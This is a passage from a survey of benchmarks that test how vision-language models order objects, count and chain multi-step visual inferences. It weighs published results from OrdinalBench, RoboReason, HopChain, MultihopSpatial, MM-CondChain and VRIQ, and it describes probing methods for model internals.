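| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.7% | 72.0% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 77.3% |
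| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.8% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 66.7% | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.0% | 55.0% | 62.0% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.2% | 39.5% | 34.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Humans | 99.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 31.7% | 81.9% |

Three Gemini and GPT models score clearly higher than people in the last column, entirely because of the time questions. These ask which historical scene, landmark or celebrity is the oldest, which depends on knowing dates. On the 900 questions about what is visible, people were right 98.7% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 94.4%.

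The best models' high scores on the quantity questions show that they compare amounts well, but not that they could put the four pictures in order. A model can find the picture with the most dogs without knowing which comes second or third, and an approximate count is enough when one picture has far more dogs than the others.

### Finding the N-th object

*OrdinalBench* (Tozaki and Miyamori, 2026) tests whether a model can move along an order one step at a time. It contains 39,000 questions about 2,600 synthetic images. In two of its three settings, 5, 10 or 20 objects form a loop, drawn flat in one setting and as a 3D scene in the other. In the third, the path runs through a maze on a grid of 7×7, 11×11 or 21×21 cells. The model starts at a given object, which counts as the first, follows a rule such as "go clockwise", and names the N-th object. N ranges from 2 to 300, so on a small loop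 the model may have to go round many times. Some questions add skip counting, in which, for example, only every second or third step counts.

The model must also write out each object it counts. Tozaki and Miyamori score this trace in two ways. Stepwise accuracy is the share of steps that match the correct trace, and the prefix score is the share of the trace completed before the first mistake. If a model's only mistake is at the fourth of ten steps, its stepwise accuracy is 90% and its prefix score is 30%.

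| Model | Flat loop | 3D loop | Maze | Prefix score, flat loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 32.8% | 30.3% | 4.3% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.8% | 14.2% | 4.0% | 24.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 32.5% | 19.8% | 3.2% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 21.7% | 10.9% | 9.3% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5 | 15.6% | 13.8% | 11.0% | 17.1% |
| Guessing | 11.7% | 11.7% | 2.5% | about 0% |

The first three columns show how often the model named the correct final object. GPT-5 did best in the mazes but worse than a 7-billion-parameter open model on the flat loop. GPT-5 and Gemini were tested on samples of 2,500 questions for each flat setting and 1,500 for the 3D one, large enough that chance doesn't explain the gap. These models are from 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

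Accuracy fell as N grew beyond the number of objects, and fell further for N between 100 and 300. At these values, many models scored below 3% in the mazes, about the level of guessing. Accuracy also fell in larger scenes. Maze scores dropped as the grid grew, and with 20 objects in the 3D loop, the average over all models was below 10%, against a chance level of 5%. Skip counting lowered accuracy most clearly on the flat loop, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 42.6% when every step counted to 11.8% when only every second step counted.

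Tozaki and Miyamori conclude that models struggle to carry out a procedure over many steps. The skip-counting result supports this, because only the rule changes while the picture stays the same. The effect of N is harder to interpret. A model can find the 137th object in a loop of ten without counting around it, because dividing 137 by ten leaves a remainder of seven, which means it is the seventh object. But the required trace has N entries, so a larger N also means a longer answer and more chances for error. Asking only for the final object would separate a failure to find it from a failure to write 300 correct entries.

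### Ordering by time, depth and position

Full sorting lowers scores further. Anupam, Lal and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReason*, built three sorting tasks from camera recordings of robots doing household jobs, such as taking the lid off a pot:

- In the time task, the model gets shuffled frames of a recording and a description of the job, and puts the frames in chronological order.
- In the depth task, it orders named objects in one frame from nearest to farthest from the camera.
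- In the left-to-right task, it orders named objects by the horizontal position of their centres.

Each task has 300 test questions, and a reply counts as correct only if the whole order is right. The table shows results for two models at the highest reasoning setting. A random order would be right 50% of the time for two items, 17% for three, 4% for four and 1% for five.

| Items | GPT-5, time | GPT-5, depth | GPT-5, left to right | Qwen3-VL-235B, time | Qwen3-VL-235B, depth | Qwen3-VL-235B, left to right |
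|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.3% | 53.3% | 77.7% | 59.7% | 71.3% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 47.3% | 32.7% | 60.0% | 32.7% | 29.7% | 58.7% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 11.0% | 37.0% | 13.7% | 17.0% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 18.7% | 5.0% | 21.0% | 7.7% | 3.3% | 19.0% |

For depth, results on pairs of objects would be a poor guide to how well models sort larger sets. Qwen3-VL-235B leads GPT-5 by 18 points on two objects, where GPT-5 scores close to chance, but the two models score about the same on three and five objects.

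Accuracy is bound to fall somewhat as lists get longer. If GPT-5 got each pair of neighbours right 77.7% of the time, with independent errors, it would order three objects from left to right correctly 60% of the time, which matches its measured score. For five objects, the same calculation gives 36%, well above the measured 21%. This gap doesn't prove that GPT-5 has extra difficulty with longer lists, because Anupam and colleagues drew the pairs at random from each set of five objects, and random pairs are usually easier than neighbouring ones.

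Anupam and colleagues found that letting models write more before answering barely improved accuracy. With five frames, raising the limit from 801 tokens at the low setting to 121,436 at the high one increased GPT-5's accuracy only from 15.7% to 18.7%. Averaged across tasks with three and five items, its accuracy differed by 1.8 points between the best and worst settings. On some pairs, low settings did better than high ones, perhaps because longer reasoning led the models to abandon correct initial answers.

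Outlining the objects sometimes helped more. Drawing boxes around them raised the score of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robots, from 35.7% to 44.0% on ordering three objects by depth and from 19.4% to 27.2% on ordering five from left to right. The boxes made GPT-5 worse at ordering three objects from left to right, so finding the objects can't be the only difficulty. On the time task, boxes and coloured outlines generally lowered scores.

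Part of the difficulty comes from the questions. A program generated the reference orders for depth and position, and a human checker had to correct the order in 26.7% of the depth questions and 15.7% of the left-to-right ones. Many object names were also ambiguous. The researchers report no human scores on the finished test, so it is unclear how far the models score below people.

Training results also suggest that the pictures contain enough information to score higher than the large models did. Anupam and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on 700 examples per task, rewarding it for the share of pairs it put in the right order. When ordering three objects, it improved from 15.7% to 66.0% on depth and from 16.0% to 67.7% from left to right, beating every large model without this training. It may have learned what the questions mean by an object's position, or regularities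 such as the robot arm usually being close to the camera. When ordering three frames, it improved only from 17.3% to 21.7%.

### Building an order from pairwise answers

If a model can compare two items but loses track of a list, a program can do the tracking for it. Anupam and colleagues tested this with merge sort, a standard sorting method that needs only comparisons of two items. To order a cup, a spoon, a bowl, a box and a lamp from left to right, it works like this:

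1. The program splits the five objects into a group of two and a group of three, and keeps splitting until every group has one object.
2. It asks the model which of the cup and the spoon is further left, and records the answer as a sorted pair. It sorts the other three objects in the same way.
3. It merges the two sorted groups. Suppose they are cup, spoon and bowl, box, lamp. The program asks about the leftmost object of each group, here the cup and the bowl. If the model says "bowl", the bowl goes first in the final list, and the next question compares the cup with the box.
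4. It continues until one group is empty, then adds whatever remains of the other group at the end.

Sorting five objects takes between five and eight comparisons. The program skips some pairs because earlier answers imply their order. It never rechecks an answer, so one wrong answer makes the final list wrong.

The table compares this method with asking GPT-5 to order all five items at once. The last column shows how often all five to eight comparisons would be right if each were as accurate as GPT-5 was on pairs and the errors were independent.

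| Task | Whole order at once | Merge sort | Expected from pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 21.0% | 23.0% | 13–28% |
| Depth | 5.0% | 5.7% | 1–4% |
| Time | 18.7% | 8.0% | 4–14% |

Anupam and colleagues conclude that merge sort improves spatial ordering, but the gains are small. Across the four models, it raised five-object left-to-right scores by one to three points, or at most nine questions out of 300. With three objects, it lowered Qwen3-VL-235B's depth score from 29.7% to 23.0%. A model that compared pairs well and only lost track while sorting would have gained far more. GPT-5's merge sort scores are close to those expected from its errors on single pairs, so its main spatial problem seems to be comparing objects.

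On the time task, by contrast, merge sort reduced Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's accuracy on three frames from 38.0% to 16.3%, about chance level. Two frames of a hand near a pot may not show whether the lid is coming off or going on, but a third frame can. Models evidently use such information when they see all the frames together, and separate pairwise comparisons discard it.

### Sorting by size and length

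Few benchmarks require models to put objects in a complete order by size or length, and there seems to be no established test of sorting groups by how many objects they contain. One of the clearest size tests, from Chen and colleagues, has 200 pictures, each showing 4 to 13 shapes of one kind, such as circles or right triangles, which the model ranks by size. All five models put more than 91% of the pairs of shapes in the correct order.

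The remaining errors were almost all between shapes of similar size. Each shape has a scale factor between 0.10 and 0.95, which sets its width and height. When two factors differed by at least 0.20, models ordered the pair correctly at least 97.5% of the time. When they differed by less than 0.10, accuracy was between 67.5% and 82.2%. Yes/no questions about a large circle and a small one would therefore reveal almost no errors, while a full ranking also requires the model to compare the closest pairs.

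A full ranking can also show what kind of mistake a model makes. In the angle task, a model that measures the wrong side of an angle reads 350° as 10° and puts it at the opposite end of the list. Chen and colleagues counted how often models placed an extreme angle closer to this wrong position than to its correct one. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Shading the inside of the angle roughly halved both rates.

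Real structures are much harder to rank than drawn shapes. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Structures*, present SSI-Bench, a set of 1,000 questions about photographs of structures such as roofs, bridges and towers. Each question asks for the order of three or four marked parts, or groups of parts, by a criterion such as length, height above the ground, enclosed area or the number of connections between them. People put all the parts in the correct order in 91.6% of questions. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 31 models, did so in 33.6%, and random ordering would get 12.9%.

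On questions about length alone, with four parts each, Gemini 3 Flash was right 35% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The 241-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 scored 6%, close to the 4% expected from guessing. More thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's overall score only slightly, from 27.1% to 29.5%.

Scores slightly above chance may not show an ability to sort. Several small models score around 30% on the questions about area and about connections, where a random order would be right 17% of the time. When two groups tie, the correct answer lists the lower-numbered group first. This makes 1, 2, 3 the most common correct answer, so a model that always gives it could beat random guessing. That would explain why the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 35% on area and Gemini 3 Flash only 27%.

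The researchers also read Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on 100 questions. It sometimes mistook the visible part of a beam for the whole beam, or compared areas in the flat image when the question concerned volumes in space. It also drew wrong conclusions from correct comparisons, such as concluding that 3 is left of 2 because "1 is left of 2" and "3 is above 1". A yes/no question about 1 and 2 would not have revealed this mistake.

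Sorting seems easier for vision-language models than judging sizes by eye. In a small experiment in *Next Token Is Enough* (2025), Qwen2-VL-7B mostly sorted lists of ten written decimal numbers correctly, though it occasionally added a number that wasn't in the list. *CIVET* (2025) found that relative size was the hardest relation between objects in simple scenes, and only Qwen2-VL and CLIP, an older image-matching model, did better than random on it.

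Other tests involve ordering but do not measure it separately. In one task from *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025), models must place a fifth playing card in a row of four that is already in ascending order, so there are only five possible answers. In a task from *RealBench* (2025), models must put up to 18 shuffled images in the order of a Chinese text, which also requires reading and matching text to images.

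### What pairwise questions miss

Yes/no questions about pairs of items test the comparisons that sorting depends on. But most yes/no tests of ordering include only one pair per picture, so they can't show whether a model's answers are consistent with each other.

Suppose A is larger than B, and B is larger than C. A model that says yes to "Is A larger than B?", "Is B larger than C?" and "Is C larger than A?" has contradicted itself, because no order satisfies all three answers. It still gets two of the three questions right, and a model with a strong yes-bias would give these answers. Using the model's answers as the comparisons in merge sort can hide the contradiction, because the algorithm may infer the third answer from the first two and skip that comparison.

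*Leveraging ChatGPT's Multimodal Vision Capabilities to Rank Satellite Images by Poverty Level* (2025) reports such cycles in 157,771 comparisons among 608 satellite images, in which ChatGPT judged which place was wealthier. Its answers contained 155,546 three-way cycles, about 2% of the largest possible number. Roughly one in every 190 groups of three images formed a cycle, whereas random answers would produce one in every four. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), language models judged written answers instead of images, and the rate of contradictions ranged from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

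Every cycle contains at least one wrong answer, but answers without cycles can also be wrong. A model that always judges size by how large things look in the image will rank a nearby cat above a distant horse. Its answers will be consistent, but many will be wrong.

A model's comparison can also depend on the order of the items in the prompt. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) had models choose the better of two answers to questions about several images. GPT-4o-mini was right 85.7% of the time with the answers in one order and 10.2% with the order reversed. Across both orders, it chose the same position nearly nine times in ten.

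A tester can check for yes-bias and cycles by asking about every pair of objects in both directions. For five objects, that takes 20 yes/no questions, such as "Is the cat to the left of the dog?" and "Is the dog to the left of the cat?" If the model answers yes to both, it shows a yes-bias, and the full set of answers reveals any cycles. Also asking the model for the complete order would show whether it sorts less accurately than its pairwise answers would allow.

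## Tests of multi-hop inference

A model sorting five objects can compare them in any order, but it has to take the hops of a multi-hop question in sequence. To answer "What is the dog nearest to the woman in the hat looking at?", it has to find the woman, then the dog nearest to her, then what the dog is looking at.

### Dependent and independent steps

In many questions that mention several steps, the later steps don't depend on the earlier ones. *HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for generating training questions, gives the example "Find the largest car, then find the tallest tree". If the question then asks about the tree, it can be answered without finding the car. Asking for the tree closest to the largest car makes the second step depend on the first.

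Whether a question requires multi-hop inference depends as much on the picture as on the wording. If the picture has only one tree, a model can identify the tree closest to the car without finding the right car, just as it can identify the only collar in the park photograph without finding the bench.

An earlier dataset, *VISREAS* (Akter, Lee and colleagues, 2024), contains about two million questions generated from descriptions of photographs. The questions follow two patterns. In a chain, one object leads to a second and the second to a third, so each step depends on the one before. In a star, one object has relations to several others, as in "the cup that is left of the plate and behind the spoon", and a model can check these relations in any order. Only the chain is multi-hop in the strict sense. The questions averaged 1.42 hops, compared with 0.52 for GQA.

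Hop counts from different benchmarks are hard to compare because a hop is not always defined the same way. When Kil and colleagues counted the hops in GQA, they did not count detecting an object as a hop. *CrossModalQA* (2026) counts moving from an image to the thing it shows as a full hop. Its questions average 3.5 hops and also require models to retrieve the relevant pictures and texts.

### A six-step question from HopChain

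Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of question. Level 1 questions are about a single object, for example its colour or the text on it. Level 2 questions are about several objects, for example which is larger or how many meet a condition. Level 3 questions chain steps from the first two levels. Every HopChain question must be at Level 3, switch between the lower levels and move from object to object. Earlier hops must also establish the objects, sets or conditions that later hops need.

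One of their examples is about an infographic on attempts to remove material from libraries:

1. Find the web address at the end of the introduction and count the letters after the slash. There are 6.
2. In a ring chart of who starts these challenges, find the category with that percentage and note its colour. The 6% slice is red.
3. Check whether the book in the top-left illustration has a cover of the same colour. It does.
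4. If the colours match, find the building icon in that colour and note its percentage, which is 16. If they don't match, the final answer is 0.
5. Add the percentage of challenges that target databases, which is 18. The sum is 34.
6. Return to the ring chart, find the percentage closest to the sum, which is 32, and subtract the letter count from step 1. The answer is 26.

A model needs the 6 to look for the right slice, and the colour red to look for the right building. Other steps depend less on each other. A model that skipped step 3 and assumed that the colours match would still answer 26. A small misreading can also leave the result unchanged. If the model read 17 instead of 18 for databases, the sum would be 33, and the closest percentage would still be 32.

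Another published example requires the model to count the eyes on a toy sheep, the eyes on a doll and the letters in a headline word, then combine the counts by arithmetic. The counts depend even less on one another here, because the model can make them in any order once it has located the objects.

### Why the chain ends in a number

HopChain supplies data for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of training in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. A number is easy to check automatically and much harder to guess than a yes or a no. Wang and colleagues add that because the hops depend on each other, a correct number usually means that the intermediate steps were correct too, though the examples show that this is not always so.

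Wang and colleagues kept a question only if four people, solving it independently, all reached the same number. They also removed questions that a weaker model answered correctly in all eight attempts.

They then trained two models, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-397B, once on their original training data and once with 6,000 to 8,000 HopChain questions added. The added questions raised each model's score on 20 of 24 benchmarks. The average gain across all 24 was about 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger one. Some gains were bigger, such as the smaller model's rise from 69.0% to 73.1% on CharXiv, a test of reading charts. Scores on HallusionBench, a yes/no test, barely changed, by −0.1 and +0.4 points.

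To test whether the length of the chain matters, Wang and colleagues also trained the smaller model on shortened questions. Its average over five benchmarks was 70.4 with the full chains, 66.7 with only the second half of each chain and 64.3 with only the last hop. Trained without any HopChain questions, it averaged 68.5, so the shortened questions seem to have lowered its score. They may not have made sense on their own, since the last step of the infographic question refers to a sum from earlier steps. The comparison would be better evidence for long chains if the shortened questions had been complete.

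### Accuracy by number of hops

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MultihopSpatial*, measured how accuracy changes with the number of hops. Annotators wrote 4,500 four-option questions about photographs, 1,500 each with one, two and three hops. A question has one hop for each kind of condition it contains: an attribute such as "round", a position such as "on the table", or a relation such as "farthest". Half the questions require the model to take the viewpoint of a person in the scene, whose left may be the viewer's right.

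These hops depend on one another less than HopChain's do. To find the farthest round object on the table, a model must apply "farthest" last, but it can apply "round" and "on the table" in either order.

Each model also had to draw a box around the object it chose. Lee and colleagues score the box by its overlap with the correct one:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them.

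An answer counts as grounded if the option is right and the overlap is at least 50%. The table averages the two viewpoints.

| Model | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | All questions | All questions, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, thinking | 80% | 59% | 55% | 64.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking on | 71% | 57% | 46% | 57.9% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking off | 26% | 21% | 12% | 19.3% | 2.0% |
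| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking on | 56% | 48% | 38% | 47.0% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking off | 52% | 46% | 37% | 45.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking on | 55% | 47% | 38% | 46.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking off | 53% | 41% | 29% | 40.9% | 33.4% |

Thinking raised GPT-5.2's score by 39 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by two. Without thinking, GPT-5.2 scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a systematic mistake or unusable replies. Part of its gain may therefore have little to do with chaining steps. For Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking helped more on three-hop questions than on one-hop questions.

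Across all 37 models, accuracy on questions from the camera's viewpoint fell from 66.2% with one hop to 42.1% with three, or from 55% to 23% after correcting for guessing. On questions from a person's viewpoint, raw accuracy fell from 31.9% to 17.7%, which is below chance. A likely reason is that models often answer from the camera's viewpoint instead, which leads them to a specific wrong option.

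More hops do not always make a question harder. In *SpatialChain* (2026), accuracy was on average 1.9 points higher on 509 multi-hop questions than on 385 single-hop ones. The researchers conclude that models have more trouble seeing each relation than combining several. Hop count alone can't distinguish these two sources of difficulty, because individual hops can vary in difficulty.

### Right answers without the right location

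On average, 59% of a model's correct answers in MultihopSpatial came without a sufficiently accurate box. Lee and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models often choose the right option through shortcuts. For some models, a simpler explanation is that they can't draw accurate boxes. Molmo2-8B chose the right option 41.8% of the time but almost never gave a box that met the threshold. Its rank rose from 35th to 10th when Lee and colleagues required only the centre of the box to fall inside the correct one. Claude Opus 4.5 drew few accurate boxes even for one-hop questions, so its low grounded score is weak evidence about its multi-hop reasoning.

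An accurate box doesn't confirm the reasoning either, because it shows only that the model could find the object it named. A model could pick one of the four options at random and outline that object, and the answer would count as grounded whenever the guess was right. Qwen3-VL-235B without thinking correctly answered only 14.8% of the three-hop questions from a person's viewpoint, worse than guessing, yet more than four fifths of those correct answers came with an accurate box.

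Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 6,791 more questions of the same kind. Its accuracy on MultihopSpatial rose from 37.8% to 62.9%, but its average on five other spatial benchmarks rose only from 56.7% to 58.0%. Most of the gain was therefore specific to this kind of question.

### Chains of conditions

*MM-CondChain* (2026) puts conditions in sequence, so that the result of each determines what the model should do next, whereas HOB-VL combines statements into one condition. For the park photograph, an instruction in this style might be: "If the dog is lying down and has a red collar, go on to the cat; otherwise answer question 1. If the cat is grey and on the bench, answer question 3; otherwise answer question 2." All the questions are multiple choice.

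A program checks each condition during construction. Gemini 3 Pro first chooses an object and lists facts about it, such as its colour and position. It then writes a condition as a short piece of code, along with a slightly altered version that should be false. The program runs both against the list of facts and keeps the pair only if the original is true and the altered version is false. Gemini then turns the code into ordinary sentences.

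The benchmark has 975 chains, based on photographs, charts and sequences of app screenshots. Each chain comes in two versions. In the true-path version every condition holds, and the correct answer belongs to the last question. In the false-path version one condition is false, and the model should stop there. If T and F are the accuracies on the two versions, the main score is

Path F1 = 2TF / (T + F).

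| Model | Photographs, true path | Photographs, false path | Photographs, Path F1 | Path F1, average of three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 45.0% | 55.9% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 33.7% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 55.3% | 45.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7% | 13.1% | 22.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 12.8% | 22.2% | 20.1% |

Many models show something like a yes-bias and behave as though every condition holds. On the true path, where every condition does hold, a model can skip the conditions and still answer the last question correctly, so GPT-4o's 83.9% is not evidence that it followed the chain. The same shortcut leads to errors on the false path, where a condition fails. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the opposite tendency and often stops when it should go on.

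On photographs, Gemini 3 Flash's Path F1 fell as chains grew longer, from 70.7% with at most two conditions to 53.9% with at most four and 47.2% with at most six. Simplifying each condition mattered about as much, raising the score from 47.2% to 65.3% with the limit still at six. Path F1 fell less with length than the formula for chained errors would suggest, since an accuracy of 84% per condition gives 71% over two conditions but only 35% over six. The comparison is rough because Path F1 combines two accuracies and a false path can end after the first condition.

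The conditions form a weaker chain than HopChain's steps because a model could check them separately, in any order, and then find the first that fails. The labels also depend on Gemini 3 Pro, which extracted the facts for photographs and checked them against the pictures. The program can confirm that a condition matches the listed facts, but it can't detect a fact that Gemini misread. This dependence may help explain why Gemini 3 Pro scored highest.

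### Diagrams and background knowledge

A model can also use background knowledge in place of an inference step. If it has learned from training that seals eat fish, it doesn't have to follow the arrow between them in a food web. Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, tested this with four-option questions about the things in diagrams and the relations between them.

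Each test pairs a quick recognition question with one meant to need slower reasoning. For relations, "Which one of the pairs is connected in the diagram?" tests recognition, and "How many entities are connected to cow?" tests reasoning. All the reasoning questions in the main tests ask for counts, so they measure counting more than long chains of inference.

Hou and colleagues generated diagrams with two to nine items and random arrows, so that knowledge of the items couldn't help. They also made versions in which arrows joined only items with related meanings, and wrote questions about 1,001 real diagrams from fields such as ecology and astronomy. Some of these questions required background knowledge. The table shows the average across nine models from 2024.

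| Questions about | Recognition | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Items, generated diagrams | 87.5% | 81.8% |
| Arrows between random items | 58.9% | 52.6% |
| Arrows between related items | 70.9% | 53.3% |
| Relations in real diagrams, no knowledge needed | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| Relations in real diagrams, knowledge needed | 68.7% | 54.5% |

Models recognized arrows 12 points better when the items in a diagram had related meanings, but their counting barely changed. Knowing that two things belong together helps a model guess which pair is connected, but not how many arrows meet at one of them. The real diagrams show a similar pattern, although the questions that need knowledge differ from the others in other ways too.

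In a case study, Hou and colleagues gave GPT-4o a food web and asked it to identify a predator and count the food chains. They then removed all the arrows in one version and replaced them with random ones in another. GPT-4o gave the same answers each time, although the random arrows had changed the correct answers. This is direct evidence that GPT-4o used a shortcut, but it comes from one diagram and two questions.

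Hou and colleagues conclude that the models' apparent understanding of diagrams is an illusion, but their results don't support so broad a claim, at least for the strongest model, GPT-4o. It recognised 76.6% of the random connections and correctly answered 70.2% of the counting questions about them, where chance is 25% and background knowledge doesn't help. GPT-4o could read many arrows, but it may not have relied on them when it could get a plausible answer from background knowledge.

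### Separating perception from reasoning

In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) tried to separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning with 1,391 IQ-style puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model must work out the rule behind a series of panels to choose the missing one. Some puzzles use geometric shapes, and others use everyday objects and scenes.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 21 models on the geometric puzzles, scored 70.9%, compared with 90.3% for people. On the everyday puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 78.2%, and people scored 97.7%. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from medium to high improved its score from 67.3% to 70.9% on the geometric puzzles and from 66.1% to 67.0% on the everyday puzzles. Each setting ran only once, so these small gains may be partly due to chance. Letting OpenAI's o3 crop, rotate and process the pictures with code raised its score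 on the everyday puzzles much more, from 55.8% to 82.7%.

For 209 of the everyday puzzles, the researchers wrote text descriptions that give the relevant visual facts without revealing the rule or the answer. They had five models describe each puzzle and then solve it in the same reply. GPT-5.2 judged whether each model's description agreed with the researchers' description, and its judgments matched a human's 92.8% of the time. The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

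| Model | Answer right | Description right | Answer right when description is right | Answer right when description is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 26.8% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 23% (43 of 184) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7% | 62.2% | 69.2% | 23% (18 of 79) |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.3% | 90.7% | 13% (2 of 16) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 85.6% | 91.1% | 90% (27 of 30) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 88.0% | 84.7% | 88.1% | 88% (28 of 32) |

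For the three older models, a wrong description usually went with a wrong answer, as one would expect if they solved the puzzle from their descriptions. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the quality of the description made no difference. These two models may have used details that they left out of their descriptions, or the judge may have rejected descriptions over details that didn't matter. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also note that a reasoning model may work out the answer before it writes the description.

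The two newer models still got 9% and 12% of the puzzles wrong after giving a description that the judge accepted. The researchers take this as a sign that accurate description isn't enough for reliable answers. Their other experiment is better evidence because it gave the models the verified descriptions along with the pictures. On the sequence puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 38.3% to 66.7%, so much of its difficulty was probably perceptual. GPT-4o gained only 2 to 6 points and still missed 10% to 17% of the puzzles, depending on the type, even with the verified descriptions. The experiment did not include the newer models.

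### Scoring the intermediate steps

If a tester asks for the result of every hop, the first wrong result shows where the reasoning failed. The correct results for the infographic question are 6, red, yes, 16, 34 and 26. A model that reported 6, red, yes, 12, 30 and 26 would have failed at the fourth hop and reached the right number by luck, and a tester who saw only the final answer would miss the error. A tester who scores the later hops must also allow for inherited errors, since the fifth result is wrong even though 12 + 18 = 30 is correct addition.

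*MM-CoT* (2025) has the model choose between complete chains of reasoning, each with a starting condition, an event meant to follow from it and an outcome. One option is valid, and every other option either describes something the picture doesn't show or contains a step that doesn't follow. The kind of wrong option a model picks shows whether it tends to fail at seeing or at inference. However, recognising a valid chain may be easier than producing one.

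A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. In a three-hop question from MultihopSpatial, three models had to find the farthest rectangular object in front of a seated person. All three mentioned "in front of" in their reasoning but chose an object that wasn't in front of the person. In *SpatialChain*, a trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B answered about 85% of the questions correctly but scored only 63% on the faithfulness of its reasoning, for single-hop and multi-hop questions alike. This suggests that some of its correct answers came with faulty explanations, though the two scores measure different things.

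A more direct check is to change the picture so that an early hop gives a different result. If the 6% slice of the ring chart were blue instead of red, it would no longer match the book, and the correct answer would change from 26 to 0. A model that had assumed a match would still answer 26. Hou and colleagues' food web with random arrows is a small test of this kind. Changing the result of each hop in turn would show which hops a model's answer depends on, even if the model never wrote them down.

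## Measurements inside the models

A wrong answer does not show where a model went wrong. If a model answers that there are three ducks when there are four, its vision encoder may have merged two ducks into one, or the encoder may have represented all four and the language part then produced the wrong number. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by examining activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for every token at every layer. This requires access to the model's internals, so almost all the measurements below come from open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, most of them much smaller than the strongest commercial models.

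### Three methods

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. To test whether a model registers the number of ducks, they could run it on many photographs of ponds, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to predict the number from them. Most probes are linear, which means that they compute a score for each possible answer as

scores = W × h + b,

where h is the activation and training sets W and b. If the probe also predicts the number correctly for new photographs, the activations contain that information in a form that a simple formula can extract.

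Tracking attention needs no training. Researchers add up the attention weights on the tokens that cover the ducks and compare the totals for right and wrong answers. Fan and colleagues used this method to compare answer formats. The weights show which parts of the image could contribute to an answer, but not how the model uses those parts.

In a causal intervention, researchers change something inside the model and see whether its answer changes. One method is activation patching. Suppose a model answers "four" for one photograph and "five" for another. Researchers run it on the first photograph again, but replace one activation with the matching activation from the second. If the model now answers "five", that activation carries information that affects the answer. Researchers can also delete or amplify activations, or move attention from one group of tokens to another.

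### Information that a model does not use

A probe can succeed even when the model does not use the information the probe finds. The probe may compute part of the answer itself. For example, if the tokens covering each duck are recognisable as duck tokens, a researcher can detect them and add them up, although the model may never have added them. Researchers also often apply a probe to the tokens inside an object's outline, whereas the model has to find the object first. The answer may also be present in an activation that later layers do not use.

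Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, used pairs of images that contain the same four abstract shapes in different places. One shape in the first image is marked, and the model must pick its copy in the second from four options. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41% of the time. A probe on the activation from which the model produces its answer was right 64% of the time. After correcting for the model's preferences among the four answer letters, the gap was still 21 points.

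Zhang then removed the part of the activation that the probe relied on or, in other runs, doubled or quadrupled it. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, so the signal the probe detected had almost no effect on the answer at that layer. The test is not conclusive, because even a direct push towards a different letter at the same layer changed only about 3% to 4% of the answers. A single layer seems to have limited influence, and the model might still use the signal across several layers.

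### Colour, material and shape

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gives a wrong answer even though it contains the evidence for the right one. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs, with questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?"

Their first probe used the model's output layer, which normally turns the last activation into a score for every word in the vocabulary. They applied it to the tokens covering the traffic light, at every layer of the language part, and checked whether "red" ranked above the other colours. A small classifier combined the rankings from all layers. A second probe used attention to check for evidence of the object itself. Together, the two probes scored a case with the evidence above a case without it 95% of the time for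 LLaVA and 91% for Qwen.

The probe found evidence for both the object and the correct attribute in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because a probe can report evidence that isn't there, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound:

share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − (share with nothing detected) / (share with nothing detected after adding noise to the object).

For LLaVA, the probe detected nothing in 15.6% of errors. The published bound of 77.5% implies that this share rose to about 69% with added noise. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%.

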